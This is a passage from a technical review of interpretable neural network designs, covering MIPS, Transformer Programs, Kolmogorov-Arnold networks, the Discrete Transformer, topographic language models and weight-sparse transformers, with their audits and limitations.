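MIPS's total of 32 and GPT-4 Turbo's total of 30 are not a fair comparison. The RNNs trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps, while GPT-4 Turbo was given one example. The benchmark also leaves out every task that the RNNs couldn't learn, some of which GPT-4 Turbo might have solved. GPT-4 Turbo's results also look partly random. It found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three, and it could add in base 6 but in none of the other bases. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try, it will succeed at least once in three tries about 66% of the time, so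 a second run could easily change which tasks count as solved.

For these reasons, it is misleading to call the 13 tasks a victory for MIPS. Lad (2024), a co-author of the MIPS paper, writes in his master's thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, that MIPS was "outperforming GPT-4 in 13 unique challenges". The MIPS paper is more careful, noting that the benchmark can never show MIPS to be better than a language model, because language models can write many complicated programs outside the class it covers. The comparison tests only whether MIPS can solve some tasks that a language model cannot.

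The comparison covers only one language model, from January 2024, so it doesn't show how current models would perform. A newer model might solve all 62 tasks, but it would write the programs without looking inside the RNNs. MIPS derives its programs from the networks' hidden states, which makes it relevant to interpretability even on tasks where a language model finds the same code. Michaud and colleagues also hope that MIPS could discover entirely new algorithms, since it doesn't rely on human code. The benchmark provides no evidence for that yet, because the tasks MIPS solved all have simple solutions that programmers already know.

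## Architectures built so that formulas and code can be read off, 2023 to 2026

MIPS works on networks trained in the ordinary way, and some of its failures came from hidden values that didn't correspond to whole numbers. Other researchers restrict the network before training so that everything it can learn translates directly into code or a formula. This makes extraction easier but training harder, because a restricted network has fewer ways to reach a solution.

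### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, applied this idea to transformers. They started from RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler already turned RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues wanted to do the reverse, by training a transformer on examples and then converting it into a Python program modelled on RASP.

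A Transformer Program divides the residual stream at each position in the sequence into separate named variables, whereas many features overlap in an ordinary transformer's stream. Most of the variables are categorical, meaning that each takes one of a fixed set of values. The stream starts with two variables, which hold the symbol at that position and the position itself. Each component reads a few variables and writes its result to a new one, so no component overwrites another's output.

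A typical attention head has a rule that pairs each value of one variable with a value of another. It finds the nearest position where the second variable has the paired value and copies a third variable from there. If no position matches, it copies from the first position. Other heads count the matches instead of copying. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs, so a table has 64 entries if each input has eight possible values.

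In the simplest task, letters and numbers alternate, and the network has to output the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier. For a1b2b2a the answer is 1. The trained network used two heads. The first copies the symbol from the previous position, so the position of the 1 also stores an "a". At the final "a", the second head looks for a position that stores an "a" and copies the symbol there, which is 1. Rewritten by hand, the program is:

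```python
def answer(symbols):
    previous = [None] + symbols[:-1]
    for i in reversed(range(len(symbols))):
        if previous[i] == symbols[-1]:
            return symbols[i]
    return "unknown"
```

The network made no mistakes on the test set.

Gradient training can't directly choose which variable a head reads, because the choice is discrete. During training, the network therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options. A number called the temperature controls how evenly it mixes them, and Friedman and colleagues lowered it from 3 to 0.01 during training. They then replaced each mixture with its most likely option and translated the resulting discrete network into Python by fixed rules. The Python program therefore behaves exactly like the discrete network, but the discrete network may behave differently from the mixed one.

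The table shows the best program for each of seven tasks, on strings of at most 8 symbols (16 for the brackets). Accuracy is the share of positions with the right output, and line counts are after automatic shortening.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Count how many symbols are equally frequent | 98.4% | 423 |
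| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| Rank the symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 |

These programs are much longer than necessary. A person can reverse or sort a string in RASP with two layers and one attention head, but the best learned programs used three layers with eight heads each. A smaller learned sorting program relies on rules of thumb. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling the later ones, which often helps because small numbers come first in a sorted list.

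With an alphabet of 16 symbols and strings up to 16 symbols long, accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below an ordinary transformer's in the hardest case. To find out why, Friedman and colleagues set parts of a string-reversing network by hand before training the rest. When every part started out random, the network got about 24% of positions right. When they set the heads' rules and the choice of inputs by hand, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. Accuracy was 40% or less when they left only the second head's rule random. The architecture can therefore express a good program that training fails to find.

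They also tested Transformer Programs on real text. At labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the Transformer Program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1. An ordinary small transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. On four text classification datasets, the program was at most three points less accurate than the ordinary transformer. But a method that ignores word order came within 1.2 points of the program on three of the four, so those three hardly test whether the program can use context.

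### Auditing the programs

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and checked complete answers as well as single positions. The best program for ranking symbols by frequency got 82.9% of positions right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For adding numbers of one or two digits, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

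A program can score perfectly on complete answers and still contain a mistake. One program for counting symbols passed every test on a random sample, but an automated search found that it answered six when given seven 4s in a row. The code showed that the program counted all seven correctly, but that its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had required a seven.

A second network with the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on every possible input. This is a good argument for readable code, because it let them trace a single failure to its cause and fix it.

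The audit also found that accuracy can collapse when the choices become discrete. Partway through training, one addition network solved 90.5% of problems while it still mixed its options, but the program extracted from it at that point solved only 14.2%. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, five runs with improved training data all exceeded 99.8% accuracy before their choices became discrete. Only one of the five final programs got every answer right, and the worst was right on 32%.

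Long programs also remain hard to understand. Two programs for frequency ranking each had 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the first program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a component that correctly counted four 4s. In the second place, this count lowered the score of the right answer, 3, by 8.6 and the score of the wrong answer, 4, by only 1.4. They did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either program.

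### Learnable functions on connections

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, aimed for formulas instead of code. Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, who had also worked on BIMT and MIPS, were among the authors. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own learnable function of one variable instead of a weight, and the neurons only add:

x′_j = Σ φ_ji(x_i),

where x_i is the value of neuron i in one layer, x′_j is the value of neuron j in the next, and φ_ji is the function on the connection between them. Each function is mainly a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. With cubic pieces on G intervals, a spline has G + 3 adjustable coefficients, so a KAN needs several times as many numbers as an ordinary network with the same wiring.

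The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and finitely many continuous functions of one variable. Multiplication, for example, needs only squares and sums:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²).

The functions in the theorem can be too jagged for a network to learn. Liu and colleagues expect that most functions in science can be built from smooth ones if the network has more layers than the theorem's construction has.

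Each function has one input and one output, so a user can plot it, but the plots only help if few functions remain. Training therefore penalizes two quantities. The first is the total size of the functions, where a function's size is the average absolute value of its output on the data. This corresponds to an L1 penalty, which did not make KANs sparse enough on its own. The second is the entropy of the sizes within each layer, which is lower when a few functions account for most of the total. Two functions of size 1 have the same total as one of size 2, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of zero. After training, the software deletes a hidden neuron if all its incoming functions or all its outgoing functions are smaller than 0.01.

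### One formula from start to finish

To illustrate the procedure, Liu and colleagues imagine a user who has data from the formula

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

but doesn't know the formula. The user starts with two inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. This gives ten functions into the hidden layer and five out of it. Training with the penalty makes four of the hidden neurons useless, and pruning deletes them. Three functions are left, one from each input to the remaining neuron and one from there to the output. Plotted, they look like a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential curve.

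The user then replaces each curve with a known function g. The software can suggest candidates, and it fits constants a, b, c and d so that c·g(ax + b) + d matches the curve. The constants are necessary because the hidden neuron can store its value on any scale. If the first two curves are 2 sin(πx) + 1 and 2y², for instance, the neuron holds

h = 2(sin(πx) + y²) + 1,

and the last curve must be exp(½h − ½). The network is equally accurate, and the fitted constants cancel out when the software combines the three pieces.

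Finally, the user trains only the constants. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the chosen functions are almost certainly right. The software then multiplies out the expression and prints 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

Choosing the known functions is the least reliable step, because different functions can look alike over a limited range. Between −1 and 1, the function 200(1 − cos(0.1y)) differs from y² by less than 0.001, but at y = 10 it gives 92 instead of 100. If the data are exact, the final training should reveal a wrong choice. Real measurements contain noise, and if the noise is larger than 0.001, both choices fit about equally well.

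The network may also learn a correct formula in an unfamiliar form. A KAN with two hidden neurons can compute a product using the identity above or the formula ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², and the user has to recognise either as xy. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), a later version, KAN 2.0, added neurons that multiply and a tool for converting networks into formulas.

Liu and colleagues argue that a KAN, like a network trained with BIMT, still gives the user something to look at when symbolic regression fails. Symbolic regression can't find a Bessel function, which has no short formula in elementary functions, unless that function is among its building blocks. A KAN can still approximate it with a spline, but the result is a curve rather than a formula.

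### KANs compared with ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs fitted formulas more accurately than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, matching either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks, all taken from the KAN paper. Because splines take more computation, KANs did less well with equal arithmetic, and were better on two of these tasks and worse on one. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets.

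Yu and colleagues then gave an ordinary network spline functions on its neurons, and it matched or beat the KANs on every formula. The accuracy advantage therefore seems to come from learning the functions rather than from placing them on connections. The same may be true of readability, which they did not measure. A network with learnable functions on its neurons could also represent the example formula with three curves, for the sine, the square and the exponential.

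Results from 2026 are mixed and depend heavily on the set-up. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the best ordinary network slightly more accurate than the best KAN, but the KAN was much smaller and faster to train. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) used a physics problem where the aim is to find the lowest energy. The KAN's energy was 0.0009 lower than an ordinary network's with default settings, but the gap shrank to less than 0.0001 once the ordinary network's activation function and learning rate were tuned. Which network reached the lower energy then depended on whether the training budget was set in steps or in seconds.

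When the goal is extraction, a small loss of accuracy would be acceptable if the extracted formula were correct. These comparisons mainly show that KANs are a reasonable choice for fitting smooth formulas, with little reason to expect them to replace ordinary networks for other tasks.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues presented the Discrete Transformer at ICML in 2026. Like Transformer Programs, it has separate variables and hard attention, but its variables are ordinary numbers, and symbolic regression replaces the lookup tables.

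At each position, the residual stream starts with the input number or numbers, and each component appends one more. A row of adjustable scores, one for each number in the stream, determines what a component reads. At the end of training, it reads only the number with the highest score.

An attention head acts as a pointer. It chooses the current position or an earlier one, based on a selected number at each position and the position's distance, and copies a number from there unchanged. A small feed-forward network does the arithmetic. It normally reads two numbers and outputs one, which keeps its function simple enough for symbolic regression. The final output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the stream.

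The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. Suppose a component has scores of 2 and 1 for two possible inputs. Ignoring the random noise added in training, it reads a mixture of 52% of the first and 48% of the second at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, the first makes up 99.995% of the mixture. As the temperature falls, training also shifts gradually to a sampling rule that can set small shares to exactly zero. The network usually learns the task while it still mixes its inputs and settles on discrete choices slightly later.

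To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues use the validation data to test whether each attention head always looks back by the same number of positions, or picks the largest or smallest number among the last few. Some heads do neither, but those heads did not affect the output on these tasks. For each sub-network, the researchers use the symbolic regression tool PySR to search for a formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs.

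The program is then assembled backwards. Starting from the output, the software drops numbers with negligible weights and replaces each remaining one with the formula or pointer that produced it, until only inputs are left. In a network for the parity of the last two bits, where x is the current bit and p the previous one, PySR found the sub-network's formula to be

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61,

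and the output was −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p. (Two heads had both fetched the previous bit, and the last term combines them.) Multiplying this out gives

0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01.

Rounding the coefficients gives x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

### The comparison with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer with MIPS on 24 tasks with whole numbers. The table gives the accuracy of the Discrete Transformer's programs after rounding to the nearest whole number, and the MIPS results that Zhang and colleagues report.

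| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference of the last two numbers; running total | solved | 100% each |
| Free body, gravity, spring | solved | 100% each |
| Parity of the last two bits, of all bits, of all zeros and of a dot product | solved | 100% each |
| AND, OR, NOT, XOR | solved | 100% each |
| Absolute value; absolute difference; whether the last two numbers are equal; running total modulo 3 | solved | 100% each |
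| Maximum and minimum of the last two numbers | solved | 100% each |
| Binary addition | solved | 99% |
| Balanced parentheses | failed | 98% |
| Division by 3 | failed | 67% |
| Motion in a magnetic field | failed | 2% |

By this count, MIPS solved 21 tasks and the Discrete Transformer 20. Without the two tasks of finding the maximum and the minimum of the last two numbers, which are not on the published MIPS list, the totals are 19 and 18 out of 22. But the selection of tasks makes a large difference between the methods unlikely, because it leaves out 27 of the 30 tasks on which MIPS failed. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules PySR's standard operations can't express.

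The Discrete Transformer also solved five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, with typical errors below 0.01. MIPS can't represent such numbers in its hidden states.

The two methods also faced different versions of some tasks. In tasks that require memory, an RNN has to learn what to store in its hidden state, whereas the Discrete Transformer predicts the outputs one at a time and can use the earlier ones. Its program for the running total adds the current number in the sequence to the one nine positions back. This makes sense if the ten inputs come first and the outputs follow, because the latest total is then always nine positions after the next input. For lists of 20 numbers the distance would have to be 19, so the printed program works only for lists of ten.

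The Discrete Transformer fell short on binary addition, division and balanced parentheses, possibly because the outputs don't directly show the carry, the remainder or the number of open parentheses. For a running total, by contrast, the previous output is all the memory a program needs.

Perfect accuracy on the test set also doesn't mean that the formula is the intended one. For the running total modulo 3, let s be the previous output plus the new input. Combining the parts of the printed program gives, approximately,

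0.90 + 0.155s − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53).

When the inputs are 0, 1 or 2, their sum s ranges from 0 to 4, and the formula's values round correctly to 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. But for s = 5 it gives about 1.3 instead of 2. The formula fits those five sums but doesn't compute remainders in general, as MIPS's rule, (a + b) % 3, does. The operations available to the search therefore affect whether the program generalises, even when the network is perfectly accurate on its task.

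### Matching the architecture to the algorithm

To test how much the design matters, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on three tasks. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with one layer.

| Heads | Sub-networks | Sum of last two | Spring | Parity of last two bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
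| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithms explain the pattern. Each head can fetch one number from another position. The sum needs only the previous number, and the output layer can do the addition. The spring's next position depends on its last two positions and the new input, as in MIPS's program. The network already has the latest position, so it needs two heads to fetch the other two numbers. Adding a second sub-network instead of a second head did not help. Parity needs only the previous bit, but its formula, x + p − 2xp, contains a product, which no weighted sum can produce. Without a sub-network, the network failed on parity even with two heads.

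The number of inputs to each sub-network also matters. A network with two layers, two heads and two sub-networks per layer failed to learn the parity of the last three bits with two-input sub-networks, but succeeded with three-input ones. Two-input sub-networks could in principle compute this parity by combining two bits in the first layer and adding the third in the second, but, as with Transformer Programs, training didn't find the available solution.

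A user who doesn't know the algorithm can start with a larger network, since extra parts rarely prevented success in these tests. However, the extra parts made the programs longer. For the sum of the last two numbers, the program grew from 22 lines in the smallest successful network to 123 in one with four layers and eight heads and sub-networks per layer. In a slightly smaller network, an L1 penalty on the output weights shortened the program from 78 lines to 22. Large networks also needed the temperature to be lowered more slowly. On the spring task, lowering it over 100 passes through the data instead of 25 reduced the training error from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

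Some algorithms would still need very deep networks. Each head copies from only one position, so collecting information from a long sequence takes many steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of layers may have to grow with the length of the input.

### Whether anyone would use such networks

One objection is that these methods explain networks that nobody would deploy. People use ordinary transformers because they perform well on hard tasks, and Transformer Programs fell far behind them on strings of only 16 symbols. As with BIMT, a readable network may also learn a different algorithm from an ordinary one trained on the same task. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the Discrete Transformer computed the maximum of two numbers as p + ReLU(x − p), but when they removed its sub-networks, it instead learned an attention head that picks out the larger number.

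The objection is weaker when the readable model is good enough to use directly. The Transformer Program outperformed the ordinary transformer it was compared with at recognising names in news articles, and a company could run the program directly. But both models were small, so the result doesn't show that readable models can compete with large language models.

Another reply is that these networks are tools for discovering algorithms and scientific laws, and the result is valuable even if nobody uses the network. Liu and colleagues describe KANs as collaborators that helped scientists discover or rediscover laws in knot theory and in the physics of disordered materials. Zhang and colleagues blocked the Discrete Transformer's access to the last two positions in the spring task, and it found another rule:

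y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1},

where y is the position and x the input. This rule is correct, but it follows from applying the usual one twice. The free-body task produced a more surprising version without any such intervention. The printed program simplifies to

y_t = 1.5y_{t−1} − 0.5y_{t−3} + x_t + 0.5x_{t−1},

which is equivalent to y_t = 2y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t. These examples show that the method can find forms that a person would not write down first. They don't yet include an algorithm that was new to the people who extracted it.

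Discovery also depends on which steps the extraction software can recognise. Zhang and colleagues studied a task in which the network looks up a value by its key. They added a third hypothesis about attention, that a head selects the position with a matching key, and the extracted program was then almost exact. They could add the right hypothesis because they already knew how the task works. With an unknown algorithm, the user would have to guess what kind of step is missing.

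## Sparse wiring in language models, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Liu and colleagues left open whether BIMT would make a large language model easier to interpret. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no language model trained with a penalty on long connections, although one may exist. BIMT combines neuron positions with sparse wiring, but the closest work on language models uses only one of these at a time. Neuroscientists gave the models' units positions and mostly left the wiring dense. Researchers at OpenAI made the wiring extremely sparse without giving the neurons positions.

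### Language models with a map

Neighbouring neurons in the brain often respond to similar things, and several groups have tried to reproduce this in transformers. BinHuraib, Tuckute and Blauch first presented *Topoformer* (2025) at a workshop in 2024. It places parts of each attention layer on a grid and limits some connections to nearby units. In a version of the language model BERT, this produced organised maps in every layer with little loss of performance.

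Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, kept all the connections and changed the loss instead. Their model resembles GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. They put the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer on a 28×28 grid and added 2.5 times the following term to the loss for each layer:

½(1 − corr(r, d)).

Here r contains the activity correlation for each pair of nearby units, and d contains the inverse distance for each of the same pairs. The term is lowest when the closest pairs have the most similar activity.

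After training, some clusters of units responded more to verbs and others more to nouns. On a clustering scale from −1 to 1, the model scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model trained without the spatial term. The model with the spatial term was slightly worse at predicting text, with a loss of 3.075 against 2.966. It scored lower on a grammar test (0.71 against 0.76) but higher on a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 against 0.65).

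*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) applied a similar idea to the weights. It arranged the neurons of each feed-forward layer on a sheet and trained their incoming weights to resemble a blurred copy of themselves, so that neighbouring neurons responded to similar inputs. Two language models trained this way, each with 125 million parameters, scored the same as or close to ordinary models on grammar tests.

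Neither of these two losses penalises long connections or removes any. Rathi and colleagues treat similar activity as a proxy for short wiring that takes little compute, but they shuffle the grid positions separately in each layer, so their loss doesn't favour short connections between layers. Rewarding neighbours for being alike also encourages near-duplicates, whereas BIMT's penalty seems to discourage them. The maps show where a model responds to verbs, but tracing how it uses that information would still mean following dense wiring. These experiments suggest that adding a spatial term need not harm a small language model much, but they don't test whether it makes the model's computation readable.

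### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and allowed only a small fraction of the weights to be nonzero, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide.

After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix. It starts at 100% and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. Unlike an L1 penalty, this rule limits the number of nonzero weights without shrinking the ones that remain.

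A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the algorithm still calculates how every weight should change. Suppose a matrix may keep two nonzero weights and currently holds 0.9, 0.012, 0 and 0. If the next step changes these to 0.9, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.002, the algorithm keeps the first and third weights and sets the other two to zero. A zeroed weight must exceed a kept weight in magnitude within a single step, which is easy only if that kept weight is small.

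Gao and colleagues also let only about a quarter of the values at each point in a layer be nonzero. They left one simple component dense, a table of how likely each token (a word or piece of code) is to follow the current one. Without it, the network would have to use some of its few weights to memorise common pairs.

### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to measure how readable the models were. In each one, a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

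The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels in an attention head, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on, much as Csordás and colleagues trained switches on weights. A node that is off outputs its average activity over the training data rather than zero, so it supplies a constant but carries no information about the current text.

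The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. A circuit that reaches this target with everything else switched off is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

They then compared a sparse and a dense model that had the same pretraining loss, so the two models predicted code equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Some of this difference comes from measuring size by counting edges. In a dense model, ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges even if most of those weights hardly matter, because none is exactly zero. But those weak connections also make a dense circuit hard to read.

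### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main parts are two neurons in the first feed-forward layer and one attention head in a later layer. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and copies a value mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

The first neuron detects quotes. It is active whenever a string opens, with either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it looks back to the opening quote, and the second as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the current position. A positive value there favours a double quote and a negative value a single one. If the text contains one opening quote, the circuit gives the same answer as this program:

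```python
def closing_quote(tokens):
    for token in tokens:
        if token in ('("', "('"):
            return '")' if token == '("' else "')"
```

The first neuron corresponds to the condition in the third line, and the second neuron corresponds to the choice in the fourth line. The parentheses appear because the model treats a parenthesis and a quote as one token. As described, the circuit has no way to pick out the latest of several opening quotes, so the model may need other parts for longer code. The two neurons and the channels of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them.

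A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages over all the tokens so far, whereas a programmer would count the open brackets. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. A later attention head applies a threshold to tell the two cases apart. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model will probably misclassify a long nested list as flat.

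Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole model, which did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the explanation predicted an error on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. Understanding each circuit this well took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set, was only partly understandable.

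### What sparsity costs

The main drawback of BIMT on toy tasks was lower accuracy. For sparse language models, the extra computation is a bigger drawback. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run.

Hardware causes much of the problem. The fastest circuits on a modern graphics chip multiply whole blocks of numbers and take as long to process a zero as any other number. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits, which can skip zeros. Skipping becomes worthwhile when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Training would gain less from it, because the algorithm still has to compute changes for the weights that are zero.

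If the total number of weights stays fixed, including the zeros, making a model sparser gives smaller, more readable circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves the predictions and shrinks the circuits, because there are more places to put the connections and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more data also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

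Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. For comparison, GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has about 85 million weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020. Patterns found in these models might help researchers recognise similar ones in larger models.

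### Circuits the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two did. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

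But the pruning method also found circuits that did not reflect the model's own computation. In one test, Drori used it to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No model would learn this rule from stories, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other cases, a node had a clear meaning in the pruned circuit but a different one in the full model.

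The most informative test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and got 77 circuits that worked well on the original sentences. Many of them used only the second name and failed when the genders matched.

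Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but even matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' necessity test rules out some false circuits but not all, since a node can matter in the full model and still do a different job once everything around it is frozen. They acknowledge that their circuits fall short on stricter tests, which replace a discarded node's activity with values from other texts. A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, because a faithful circuit should keep working whichever ones are chosen.

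Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. A circuit is more convincing when it predicts how the whole model will fail, as the bracket circuit did. For most of the 20 tasks, the evidence is the circuit's size and the two tests with average values.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues also wanted to learn about ordinary models, so they tried to link a new sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained translators, called bridges, placed before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

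Training rewards accurate translation at each bridge. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. This pushes the sparse model to work similarly to the dense model at each layer, not just to give the same answer.

If the bridge works, changing a readable neuron in the sparse model should correspond to a meaningful change in the dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they changed the channel that holds the quote type from double to single and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, a model must write a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". Shifting the relevant channel made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect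 was weaker than in the first task.

These two examples are hand-picked, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The examples show that the dense model responds to the translated change, but not that it computes the answer through the same steps as the sparse circuit. Training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, would take less compute than training it on everything the dense model can do.

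### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but those weights may do other things on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one can describe a single weight's role across all of a model's text. They set one weight in a feed-forward layer to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They showed the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.

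A good function should be true where the weight matters and false elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3402, the function recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.3409, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, so it is 80%. The threshold for counting a weight as interpretable is 75%. The function must also be true for at most half of the text, because otherwise a function that is always true would recover 100% of the effect.

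One weight in the OpenAI model passed with the rule that the current token is "import" or "from". The table's first column of results uses the text the language model wrote the functions from, and the second uses new text. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Training text | Same text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
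| Sparse, from Drori | Simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | Simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All percentages are shares of the nonzero weights tested. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, serves as a control, but it was trained on a much wider range of text than the others. Drori's two models are a better comparison because they share a design and a training text. Of those two, the sparse model has about six times as many interpretable weights.

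The gap is probably real, because it persisted when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold or the language model that wrote the functions, and when they compared only weights with effects of similar size. The percentages are less certain, because before the stricter test they varied by up to 30 points depending on which model wrote the functions.

Even in the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the weights at zero need no explanation, so most of a sparse model's parameters are accounted for, but that explains little about how the model works. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most of them check for particular tokens, and few check beyond two or three tokens away. Some of the weights without a reliable description may therefore have a sensible role that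 such a function can't express, such as mattering only inside an open string.

### Looking for sparse structure after training

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues tried to get sparse wiring without training a sparse model (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*). They take a weight matrix W from an ordinary model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. This inserts a row of intermediate units between the layer's inputs and outputs. A connects each unit to a few inputs, and B connects it to a few outputs.

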